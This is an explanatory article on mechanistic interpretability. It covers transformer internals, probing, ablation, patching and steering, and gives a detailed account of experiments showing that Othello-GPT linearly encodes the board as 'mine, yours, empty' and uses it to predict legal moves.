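# Emergent internal structure in language models: Othello-GPT's board, the indirect-object circuit and function vectors

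## Background: transformers, and how researchers look inside them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it only on this task. They run text through the network, compare its prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjust the weights (the stored numbers that determine what the network computes) to make that token slightly more probable. This procedure does not specify how the network should arrive at a prediction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

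The network might rely on surface statistics, which Kenneth Li describes in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023) as a long list of correlations with no causal model of the process that generated the text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a blunter version, in which the model tallies, at enormous scale, how often "dog" and how often "cat" comes after "The best pet is a". Alternatively, the network might compute something about the process behind the data, such as the position on the board when the text is a record of a game. Beckmann and Queloz favour a mixed picture, in which models memorise fragments of text and learn word-sequence counts but also contain more elaborate mechanisms. If they are right, researchers have to ask the question separately for each behaviour.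 Researchers also can't answer it from the output alone, because a big enough table of correlations can give the same output as a real computation.

Researchers have studied three behaviours unusually closely. Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of Othello moves, holds the state of the board in its internal numbers. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced that choice to 26 components. In larger models, a vector built from the outputs of a few components encodes a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, that the prompt conveys only through examples.

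People in the field call such structures emergent. The word has a modest meaning here: nobody designed the structure into the network, and no part of the training signal asked for it directly. Othello-GPT's training supplied moves and never a board, and it scored only the next move. Training still shaped the structure indirectly, because whatever lowers prediction error tends to survive. (The word also has another use, for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, which is a different matter.)

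### From tokens to a prediction

All of these models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to a prediction. Activations are the numbers the network computes during that run, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training.

A forward pass starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position in the text. From then on every position has its own running vector, the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer never overwrites this vector. It only adds to it, in two steps. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell-1$; then layer $\ell$ computes

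$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) After all the layers, the final vector is the original token vector plus the output of every component on the way. Because this is a sum, researchers can ask how much any single component contributed. Elhage and colleagues also point out that information a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component actively cancels it. Layers far apart can therefore communicate, with one writing in some direction of the space and the other reading from it.

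The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each, and "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. Heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Each head computes two things, where to attend and what to copy:

$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V h_s.$$

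On the left, the head compares a "query" from the current position $t$ with a "key" from each position $s$ up to and including $t$, where queries and keys are vectors of size $d_{\text{head}}$. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. On the right, the head takes a "value" from each position, mixes the values by those weights, and adds the result to the stream at $t$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only where the head attends, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable. A picture of where a head attends therefore doesn't show what it writes, and a claim about the head needs evidence for both.

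The best-known example is the induction head. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and copies it, which makes "sat" more likely as the next token. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head in an earlier layer writes information at each position about the token just before it. The position of "sat" therefore contains information about "cat", which the induction head's query matches. This mechanism needs two heads in sequence, and the researchers found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

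An MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the other half of a layer, processes the vector $h$ at each position without access to the other positions. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. This projects the vector into a larger space, often four times larger, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and projects the result back. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs transform information and do much of the recall of stored facts.

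After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

This anatomy also makes the surface-statistics hypothesis more precise. A model with no layers can predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that the best it can do is approximate how often each token follows each other token in the data, as "Obama" follows "Barack". On their analysis, a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs combines those frequencies with a set of "skip-trigrams", adjustments of the form "if A came earlier and B is here, C is more likely". The hypothesis is close to literally true of these tiny models. It fits induction heads less well, because they apply a rule, which is to repeat whatever followed the current token last time. Millière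 and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, contrast this with memorised statistics about which tokens tend to follow which.

### Decodable, used, computed

When a researcher reports that a model "represents" the position on a board, they could mean any of three things, which people often confuse.

The weakest claim about a board position inside a model is that it is **decodable**, meaning that researchers can work it out from the activations alone. A stronger claim is that the model **uses** this information, so that changing it inside the network changes the output to match. The strongest claim is that the model **computes** with it by a procedure researchers can describe. They must be able to name the components that derive the position from the moves, the operation each performs, and how later components turn the position into a prediction.

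Millière and Buckner give an everyday example of information that can be decoded but isn't used. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a person with good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses it. A transformer can hold a lot of unused information like this, because the residual stream accumulates everything that any component adds, whether or not a later component reads it.

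In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) measured the gap in a vision transformer (the same architecture applied to patches of an image) that they had fine-tuned to count black shapes. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained objects. Yet when they replaced the activations at those patches with activations from an image with a different count, the model's answer did not change. In the middle layers, the classifier recovered the count poorly, but moving one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two.

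The late-layer result is not very surprising, because a standard vision transformer reads its answer from a single summary token, so nothing at the object patches can affect it after the last attention layer. Language models have a similar limit, since they predict the next token from only the final position's vector. The middle-layer result is more troubling for anyone who relies on decoding, because the classifier there largely failed to detect information that the answer depended on. That information was apparently not a clean count, since transplanted activations never restored the full total with four objects. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images in one small model, and they call their account of the mechanism preliminary.

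It is also hard to infer what a component computes from evidence that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but permanently lesioning the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits. The silencing experiment alone suggests that the region produces the song, because it cannot distinguish this disturbance from the loss of the region's own function.

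### The tools, and what each can support

A **probe** is a small classifier that tests whether a property can be decoded from a model's activations. Researchers train it on the frozen model's activations, using known labels for the property. In the simplest, linear case it computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ from the activations $h$, where $g$ turns scores into a class. A more flexible probe may compute the property itself from other information in the activations, or fit noise. One check, which Barez and colleagues recommend and credit to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Even a probe that passes supports only the claim that the information is there, and one that fails doesn't show that the information is absent, as the middle layers of the counting model illustrate.

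**Sparse autoencoders** also read activations without changing them, but they need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set: $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

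so that $\lambda$ sets the price of using more directions. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given direction is strongest and give it a name. What comes out is a list of candidates for what the activations encode. It isn't the only possible list: Hu and colleagues note that such decompositions are not unique. Nor does an accurate reconstruction with sensible names guarantee that the model relies on those directions, a point that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes.

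To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to intervene by changing an activation during a forward pass and observing the output. **Ablation** removes a component's information. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is simple but arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on the average output roughly as a constant, and they found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. If a head always outputs some name, mean ablation removes the information about which name it is but keeps the information that it is a name. The choice of reference set therefore determines what information is removed.

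Ablation also works on a single direction. If a linear probe reads a yes-or-no property along direction $w$, then

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

deletes whatever that probe could read and leaves the rest. This is amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced it, found that how well a probe reads a property need not track how much the property matters to the task.

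A drop in performance after ablation is evidence that the model uses the ablated component, but its size can overstate or understate the component's importance. Zeroing an output may disrupt later components that don't use the information it carries. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for the loss of an attention head, by an amount that varied with the input. If performance doesn't drop at all, another component may be able to do the same job.

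**Activation patching** replaces a component's activation with one from another run, rather than deleting it. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". Researchers run the model on the France prompt and store its activations, then run it on the Germany prompt and substitute the stored activation at one component. If the output moves from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information that the answer depends on. Researchers often measure the shift as the change in the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Berlin". Patching usually supports a more specific claim than ablation about what information the model uses, because the two prompts differ in one respect and the component receives an activation that the model produced. The result still depends on the pair of prompts and on the measure.

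**Adding a vector** to an activation is the bluntest of the interventions: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to get $v$ is to subtract the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another. Beckmann and Queloz describe a closely related experiment, in which researchers at Anthropic found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the direction can change the output, but not whether the model relies on it at ordinary strengths, and a pushed activation may act through pathways that normally do something else. Barez and colleagues accept this kind of result as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

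None of these tools can show by itself that a model follows a proposed procedure. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to commit first to the operation that a component supposedly performs, and then to derive where an intervention should have an effect and which later quantities should or should not change. The account of induction heads can be tested this way. It predicts that the head's attention will land on the token after the earlier occurrence, that removing the earlier head will spoil the match, and that text without repetition will hardly be affected. Barez and colleagues report that ablations and tracing of the connections between heads support the account in small attention-only models. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models with MLPs.

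## Reading the Othello board from a model's activations

Othello is a board game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken straight line of one or more opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the same colour as the new one. All the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never move or leave the board, so a game lasts at most 60 moves. The player with more discs at the end wins.

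Othello is useful here because its discs change colour. Suppose black opens at C5, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The white disc at D5 is now between C5 and a black disc at E5, so it turns black. If white replies at C6, the same disc is on the diagonal between C6 and a white disc at E4, so it turns white again. The written record of this game is just "C5, C6", although D5 has changed colour twice. A reader can find the occupied squares by ticking off the moves, but to find the colours they have to replay the game and apply the flipping rule at every step.

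### A network trained on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on such records and called it Othello-GPT. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and a residual stream of 512 entries. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) counts about 25 million weights. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Every token starts as a random vector, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 lies directly below B4, that the squares form a grid, or that there are two players.

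The training data were 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. Because the moves follow no strategy, the network predicts best by giving every legal move equal probability, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as learning to do this. Li and colleagues trained a second network on expert games from a collection of about 140,000.

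They then checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal at each step of games held out from training. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

A network could score well on this test by memorising games. To check, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed one of the four possible opening moves, C5, and everything that follows from it. That is a quarter of the game tree, the branching diagram of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, on sequences that the network had never seen. This rules out a stored list of games as the explanation. It doesn't rule out a large set of rules of thumb about which moves tend to become legal after which others, since those could carry over from the remaining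 three quarters of the tree. Li and colleagues also note that different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the test positions had probably come up in training by another route. (The network sees only moves, so it would have to work out that two routes end in the same place.)

### Probing for black, white and empty

To find out whether the network's activations contain the board, Li and colleagues trained probes. The input $x$ is the residual-stream vector at the latest move, taken after a given layer, and the output is three probabilities for one square: black, white or empty. They tried two kinds of probe:

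$$p_{\text{linear}}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad p_{\text{two-layer}}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big).$$

The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 entries for each of the three answers and picks the answer with the largest sum. The two-layer probe first computes a set of intermediate weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (the ReLU step), and then combines the results into scores. The ReLU step lets the probe respond to combinations of features and not just to their sum.

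These are the percentages of squares that the probes got wrong, by layer, for the network trained on random games and for an untrained network with the same architecture:

| After layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Two-layer probe, untrained network | Two-layer probe, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
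| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong a little under half the time. Probes on the untrained network do better than that because even random weights pass on some information about earlier moves, so the untrained network is the more useful baseline. Linear probes do only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and their error never falls below 20%. Two-layer probes improve much more, with errors as low as 1.7% after layer 7. Random variation in probe training is too small to explain this improvement, since the error rates had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 percentage points across 100 random seeds.

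The board was noticeably harder to read from the network trained on championship games. Two-layer probes misclassified at least 9.4% of squares at every layer of the network. This network was trained on far fewer games, and those games reflected strategy as well as rules, so the experiment doesn't show which difference made the board harder to read.

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Every component of a transformer starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so it can directly read off a property that lies along a direction in the stream. Many methods for studying these models, such as deleting or adding a direction, assume that the important properties are stored this way, so a nonlinear board representation would have been awkward for the field.

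### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the earlier linear probes had done poorly because of their labels. They trained new linear probes on the unchanged network that Li and colleagues had released, replacing the labels "black, white, empty" with "mine, yours, empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" when black is to play and "yours" one move later, even if it has stayed black.

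With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly in 1,000 games held out of the probes' training. With the old labels, linear probes on the same network reached at most 75.0%, while the more flexible two-layer probes reached 98.7%. Guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%.

A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Take one occupied square. Let $m = +1$ if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and $m = -1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t = +1$ if it is black's turn and $t = -1$ if it is white's. Finally, let $c = +1$ if the disc is black and $c = -1$ if it is white. There are four cases:

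| Whose turn | Whose disc | $t$ | $m$ | Colour | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | Mine | +1 | +1 | Black | +1 |
| Black's | Yours | +1 | −1 | White | −1 |
| White's | Mine | −1 | +1 | White | −1 |
| White's | Yours | −1 | −1 | Black | +1 |

In every row $c = m \cdot t$. Colour is the product of ownership and turn. Now suppose that the network's activations contain $m$ and $t$ along two directions. A linear probe for colour has to find numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ such that $am + bt + d$ is positive for the black discs and negative for the white ones. The two black cases require

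$$a + b + d > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + d > 0,$$

which add up to $2d > 0$. The two white cases require

$$-a + b + d < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a - b + d < 0,$$

which add up to $2d < 0$. No $d$ satisfies both. Geometrically, the four cases are the corners of a square, black discs occupy one pair of opposite corners and white discs the other, and no straight line separates the pairs. The best a line can do is get three corners right. (This is the classic XOR problem, from the logical operation "one or the other but not both".)

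A two-layer probe has no such difficulty. For these four points,

$$m \cdot t = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - t) - 1,$$

so two intermediate units per square are enough to turn ownership into colour. This accounts for the pattern that Li and colleagues found. The network had stored ownership in a linear form all along, their linear probes could not convert it into colour, and their two-layer probes could.

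Ownership also suits the network's task better than colour does. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own. This rule is the same for both players, but stating it in terms of black and white would require two versions and a switch between them on every move. Nanda and colleagues admit that the encoding looks sensible in hindsight, and they take the fact that nobody had looked for it as a warning that researchers can easily project their preconceptions onto a model. They also doubt that "linear" is a property of the representation alone. For example, a neuron in a model of physics that stored the square of the distance between two objects would encode distance nonlinearly. But Newton's law of gravitation uses the squared distance, so one could equally call this a linear code for the natural variable.

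*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also reports that Othello models encode the board linearly, and more strongly in the later layers of deeper models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites evidence of a linearly encoded board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

The 99.6% figure is an average over squares, and it slightly overstates how well the board is read. If errors were independent across the 64 squares, only about 77% of boards would be read without a mistake. Errors aren't independent, and Nanda and colleagues found that they become more common towards the end of the game.

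### Could the probe be doing the work?

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the original two-layer probes may have computed the board themselves. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations, replay the game and output the correct board. It would succeed on any network that kept a record of the moves.

The same two-layer probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, so it can't reconstruct the board from just any encoding of the moves. But training might only have encoded the moves in a form that lets a small probe compute the board. And if the network stores ownership, the two-layer probe did part of the computation itself by multiplying ownership by turn to get each disc's colour.

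A linear probe is less able to compute the board itself, because a weighted sum can't replay a game. But a network can track who placed each disc without modelling flips, and that player often still owns the disc. A linear probe that picked up only this information would appear to have found a rough version of the board.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such shortcuts go. The idea is to compute a floor for every probe, meaning the accuracy that one can reach from a simple description of the input without using the network at all. For Othello, Garg built three descriptions, each richer than the last:

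- The first contains only the move number and the position of the square.
- The second adds whether either player had played on the square within the last four moves, which of them it was, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- The third adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who, and how many moves ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

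None of the three baselines involves working out which discs were flipped. With the best of several classifiers, they reached 62%, 66% and 80% accuracy at labelling squares black, white or empty, compared with 46% for always giving the most common answer. The third baseline reached 81% when the labels were mine, yours and empty. Most of that accuracy comes from empty squares, which are easy to classify. On occupied squares alone, knowing who placed each disc gave the right answer about 65% of the time.

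Garg then ran the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 new random games, and its top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions. Using these games, Garg compared linear probes that took as input the third description, the network's activations, or both.

| Labels | Placement without flips | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 76.8% | 74.5% | 76.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 80.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |

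With black and white labels, a linear probe is no more accurate on the activations than on a summary of who placed which disc (the change is −0.1 percentage points). The original study's linear probes, which were just under 80% accurate, were therefore no evidence that the network had worked out the board, even roughly. With ownership labels, the accuracy of Garg's linear probe rises from 80.8% on the placement summary to 98.6% on the activations. This is a good answer to the objection, because the probe could not work out the current board from the summary alone, so the network must already have done most of the computation that flipping requires.

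Garg also expresses each result as the share of the remaining distance that a probe covers. If $A$ is the probe's accuracy and $A_0$ is the floor, the share is

$$U = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for perfect accuracy, which is the exact maximum for Othello because the moves fully determine the board. The linear ownership probe covers 92% of the distance from the strongest floor to perfect accuracy. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white covers only 45%, but it was trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, and Garg treats the figure as a lower bound. The two-layer probes of Li and colleagues reached 98.3% accuracy, which would cover roughly nine tenths of the distance from the same floor, ignoring the difference in test games.

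These results depend on what the floor includes. Garg didn't build a description that approximates flips with rules of thumb. Such a description would score higher than 81% and shrink the network's share, though it would have to be very accurate to close the gap of nearly 18 points. Garg also states that a floor doesn't show whether the network uses the board when it predicts a move.

### Squares and colours bound together

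A linear reading of the board consists of 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares. A list of these directions doesn't show whether the one for "C4 is mine" is related to those for "C5 is mine" or "C4 is empty". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) asked whether the 192 directions are built from a smaller set of shared parts.

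They borrowed a scheme that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in a neural network. Each square $s$ gets a vector $r_s$, and each of the three possible contents (mine, yours, empty, which they call colours for short) gets a vector $f_c$. To record that square $s$ contains $y(s)$, one multiplies every entry of $r_s$ by every entry of $f_{y(s)}$, which gives a matrix. The whole board is the sum of these matrices:

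$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}.$$

To read a square, one multiplies from both sides:

$$r_s^{\top} B f_c = \sum_{s'} (r_s \cdot r_{s'})\,(f_{y(s')} \cdot f_c).$$

If the square vectors are all at right angles and have length one, every term except the one for $s$ disappears. The remaining term is $f_{y(s)} \cdot f_c$, which is largest for the correct content as long as the content vectors are well spread out. If there are fewer dimensions than squares, the square vectors can't all be at right angles, so the other squares contribute some interference.

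Lee and colleagues trained a probe of this form, which learns the square vectors, the content vectors and a linear map from the network's activations to $B$. With 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for contents, it read the board with 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. This is a larger saving than a standard compression method, truncated singular value decomposition, could get from redundancy in the ordinary probes' 192 directions. When the researchers used that method to compress the directions to about the same number of parameters as the structured probe, accuracy was only 85%, and reaching 99% took 50% more parameters.

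The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which nobody gave the network. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board. Some of this resemblance could come from the games, because adjacent squares tend to hold related contents. To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by adding up random vectors for the contents of each square in real positions. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were for Othello-GPT, and 24% for the artificial activations. Real game positions therefore account for only part of the geometry.

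Lee and colleagues also used the probe to change the board represented in the model's activations. To turn a disc at square $s$ from "yours" to "mine", they replaced the term $r_s f_{\text{yours}}^{\top}$ in the matrix with $r_s f_{\text{mine}}^{\top}$, translated the difference back into a vector in the residual stream, and added it at every layer. Over 1,000 test positions, the network's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the altered board almost without error, including when they changed several squares at once. However, they chose the strength of the added vector separately for each test position, which makes the result look better than a single fixed strength would.

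Adding the ordinary linear directions worked about equally well, so the interventions can't show that the network stores squares and contents as separate parts. The similar results are expected because the linear directions can be largely reconstructed from the structured probe's parameters. With 64 dimensions for squares, the reconstruction is nearly perfect but means little, since a probe that size can simply copy the 192 directions in another format. With 56 dimensions it can't, and the reconstruction is still close. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only that the directions can be factored into squares and contents, not that the network itself represents the board this way.

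## Editing the board to test whether the model uses it

Accurate probes show that Othello-GPT's activations contain the board, but not that the network uses it to predict moves. To test that, researchers edit the activations to encode a slightly different board, let the rest of the forward pass run, and check whether the predicted moves are legal on the new board. For example, suppose that in one row D3 is mine, D4 and D5 are yours, and D6 is empty. D6 is a legal move for me because a disc there would trap D4 and D5 against D3. If researchers change D5 to "mine" in the activations, the disc next to D6 no longer belongs to the opponent, so this row no longer makes D6 legal, though another line might. D6 should then become improbable if the network computes its moves from the represented board, but stay probable if it gets them from the list of moves by some other route, because the list hasn't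 changed.

Changing D4 instead of D5 should have no such effect, because a disc on D6 would still trap D5 between itself and the new "mine" disc on D4.

### Counting wrong moves

To score an edit, Li and colleagues compare the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's $N$ most probable predictions. They add the number of illegal predictions (false positives) to the number of legal moves missing from the predictions (false negatives). Say the edited board has four legal moves, B5, C6, E2 and F4, and the top four predictions are B5, C6, E2 and D6. D6 is a false positive and F4 is a false negative, which makes two errors.

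Errors always come in pairs because both lists have $N$ entries, so every illegal prediction takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions therefore means about 60 illegal predictions, in at most 60 positions.

For comparison, the researchers score the unedited network's predictions against the edited board. This gives fewer than three errors on average, because changing one disc leaves most of the legal moves unchanged.

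The score depends only on the ranking, so a legal move that barely makes the top $N$ counts as much as one with high probability. Li and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over the legal moves and found a similar trend.

### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues edited the board through their two-layer probes:

1. They run the network on a partial game up to a chosen starting layer and take the residual-stream vector $x$ at the latest move.
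2. They choose a target board $B'$ that differs from the current board in one square, and compute a loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the cross-entropy) that is large when the probe's reading of $x$ disagrees with $B'$.
3. They keep the probe fixed and change the activation a little in the direction that reduces the loss, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and repeat this several times:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

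4. They put the edited vector back, compute the next layer, edit its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer. Then they read off the predicted moves.

Training a probe adjusts the probe to fit the activations. Here the researchers adjust the activations to fit the probe.

They edited several layers because attention heads in later layers copy information from earlier positions, whose vectors still reflect the original game. In one example, they recoloured the disc on C4 after layer 5, but the probe's output after layer 6 showed the original colour again. The new colour lasted only when they repeated the edit in later layers. Editing from layer 4 onwards worked best. Edits that start too early change vectors that don't yet contain a reliable board, and starting too late leaves too few layers to turn the new board into new moves.

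The researchers tested the method on 1,000 edited boards that could arise in a legal game and 1,000 that could not. On the reachable boards, the network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without an edit. On the unreachable boards, it made 0.06, compared with 2.59.

Unreachable boards are a harder test than reachable ones. In both sets, the edited board contradicts the moves in the input, but some other sequence of moves leads to each reachable board. That board may have appeared in training, where the network could have learned which moves tend to be legal there. No training game contains an unreachable board, so the later layers have to work out the legal moves from the discs themselves. However, each unreachable board is only one disc away from a reachable position. The rest of the board is familiar, so the test mostly concerns lines that run through the changed disc.

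### Adding a single direction

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient search with one vector addition per layer. To change a square, they multiplied the linear probe direction for its new state, such as "C4 is mine", by an adjustable strength and added the result to the model's activations.

An earlier version of the method, in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, flipped the sign of the activation's coordinate along a direction that separates "mine" from "theirs". If $x$ is the activation and $d$ is a unit vector in that direction, the edit replaces the coordinate $c = x \cdot d$ with $-Xc$, where $X$ is a chosen strength.

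Recolouring a disc by addition left 0.10 errors on average over 1,000 cases, against 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors, against 2.73 without an edit and 0.11 with the gradient method. Erasing is a demanding case because an occupied square never becomes empty in Othello.

The simpler edit is also better evidence. Gradient descent can search all 512 dimensions for a vector that makes the probe output the target board, and the vector it finds might not encode the board the way the network normally does. With addition, the researchers can tune only the edit's strength and which layers it applies to.

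Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or that the network may partly repair its computation after an edit. But editing one layer was enough in an example from *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. Baldwin trained a new copy of the network on 5 million games and recoloured two discs by adding vectors after layer 4 alone. The predictions were close to perfect, and the newly legal moves were as probable as the other legal moves.

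In another of Baldwin's examples, recolouring A1 should not have affected any legal move, but it made B4 improbable. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit had also recoloured B2. The model's predictions were correct for the board that the probe now decoded from the activations, rather than the intended board. This is what one would expect if the later layers use the represented board, although it is a single example.

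In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) repeated the addition experiment in networks trained on two games at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. Directions from ordinary Othello probes changed the represented board in this variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions did, although the average cosine similarity between the two sets was only about 0.67, where 1 means identical. An edit can therefore work with an approximate direction, so its success doesn't identify the exact direction that the later layers use.

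### Mapping the squares behind a prediction

The same edits can show which squares a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues record the probability $p_0$ that the network gives a move, change one square $s$ in the represented board, and record the new probability $p_s$. The square's score is

$$S_s = p_0 - p_s,$$

which is high if changing the square makes the move less likely. They repeat this for every square and colour the board by score. They call the result a latent saliency map, because it attributes the prediction to parts of the internal board and not to moves in the input.

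For the network trained on random games, the squares that make the move legal score high and nearly all others score lower, whereas for the network trained on championship games, many other squares also score high. Li and colleagues find this plausible because an expert's choice depends on the whole position, not only on which moves are legal. Imprecise edits may also have contributed, since the probes decode the board much less accurately from the championship network.

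The maps give low scores to some squares that matter under the rules. In the row from D3 to D6, changing D3 or D5 can make a move at D6 illegal, but changing D4 can't, so D4 gets a low score even though the move would flip it. If the move also traps discs along a diagonal, it stays legal when any one disc in the row is changed, and the whole row may score low. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which come from changing one square at a time and would appear even in maps of a program that applied the rules perfectly.

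### How use depends on depth

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* tested when and where an edit has an effect. The researchers took two possible next moves from the same position and gave the network one of them. They then edited a single layer so that its activations encoded the board the other move would have produced. If the edit works, the network's logits should resemble those it produces when given the other move. The researchers measured this resemblance over 50 games.

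Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the last two of the eight layers, although linear probes read the board from those layers with 99.5% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the board is complete by the middle layers and that the network mostly uses it there to choose its moves. If so, the board is still readable in the last layers because nothing has removed it from the residual stream.

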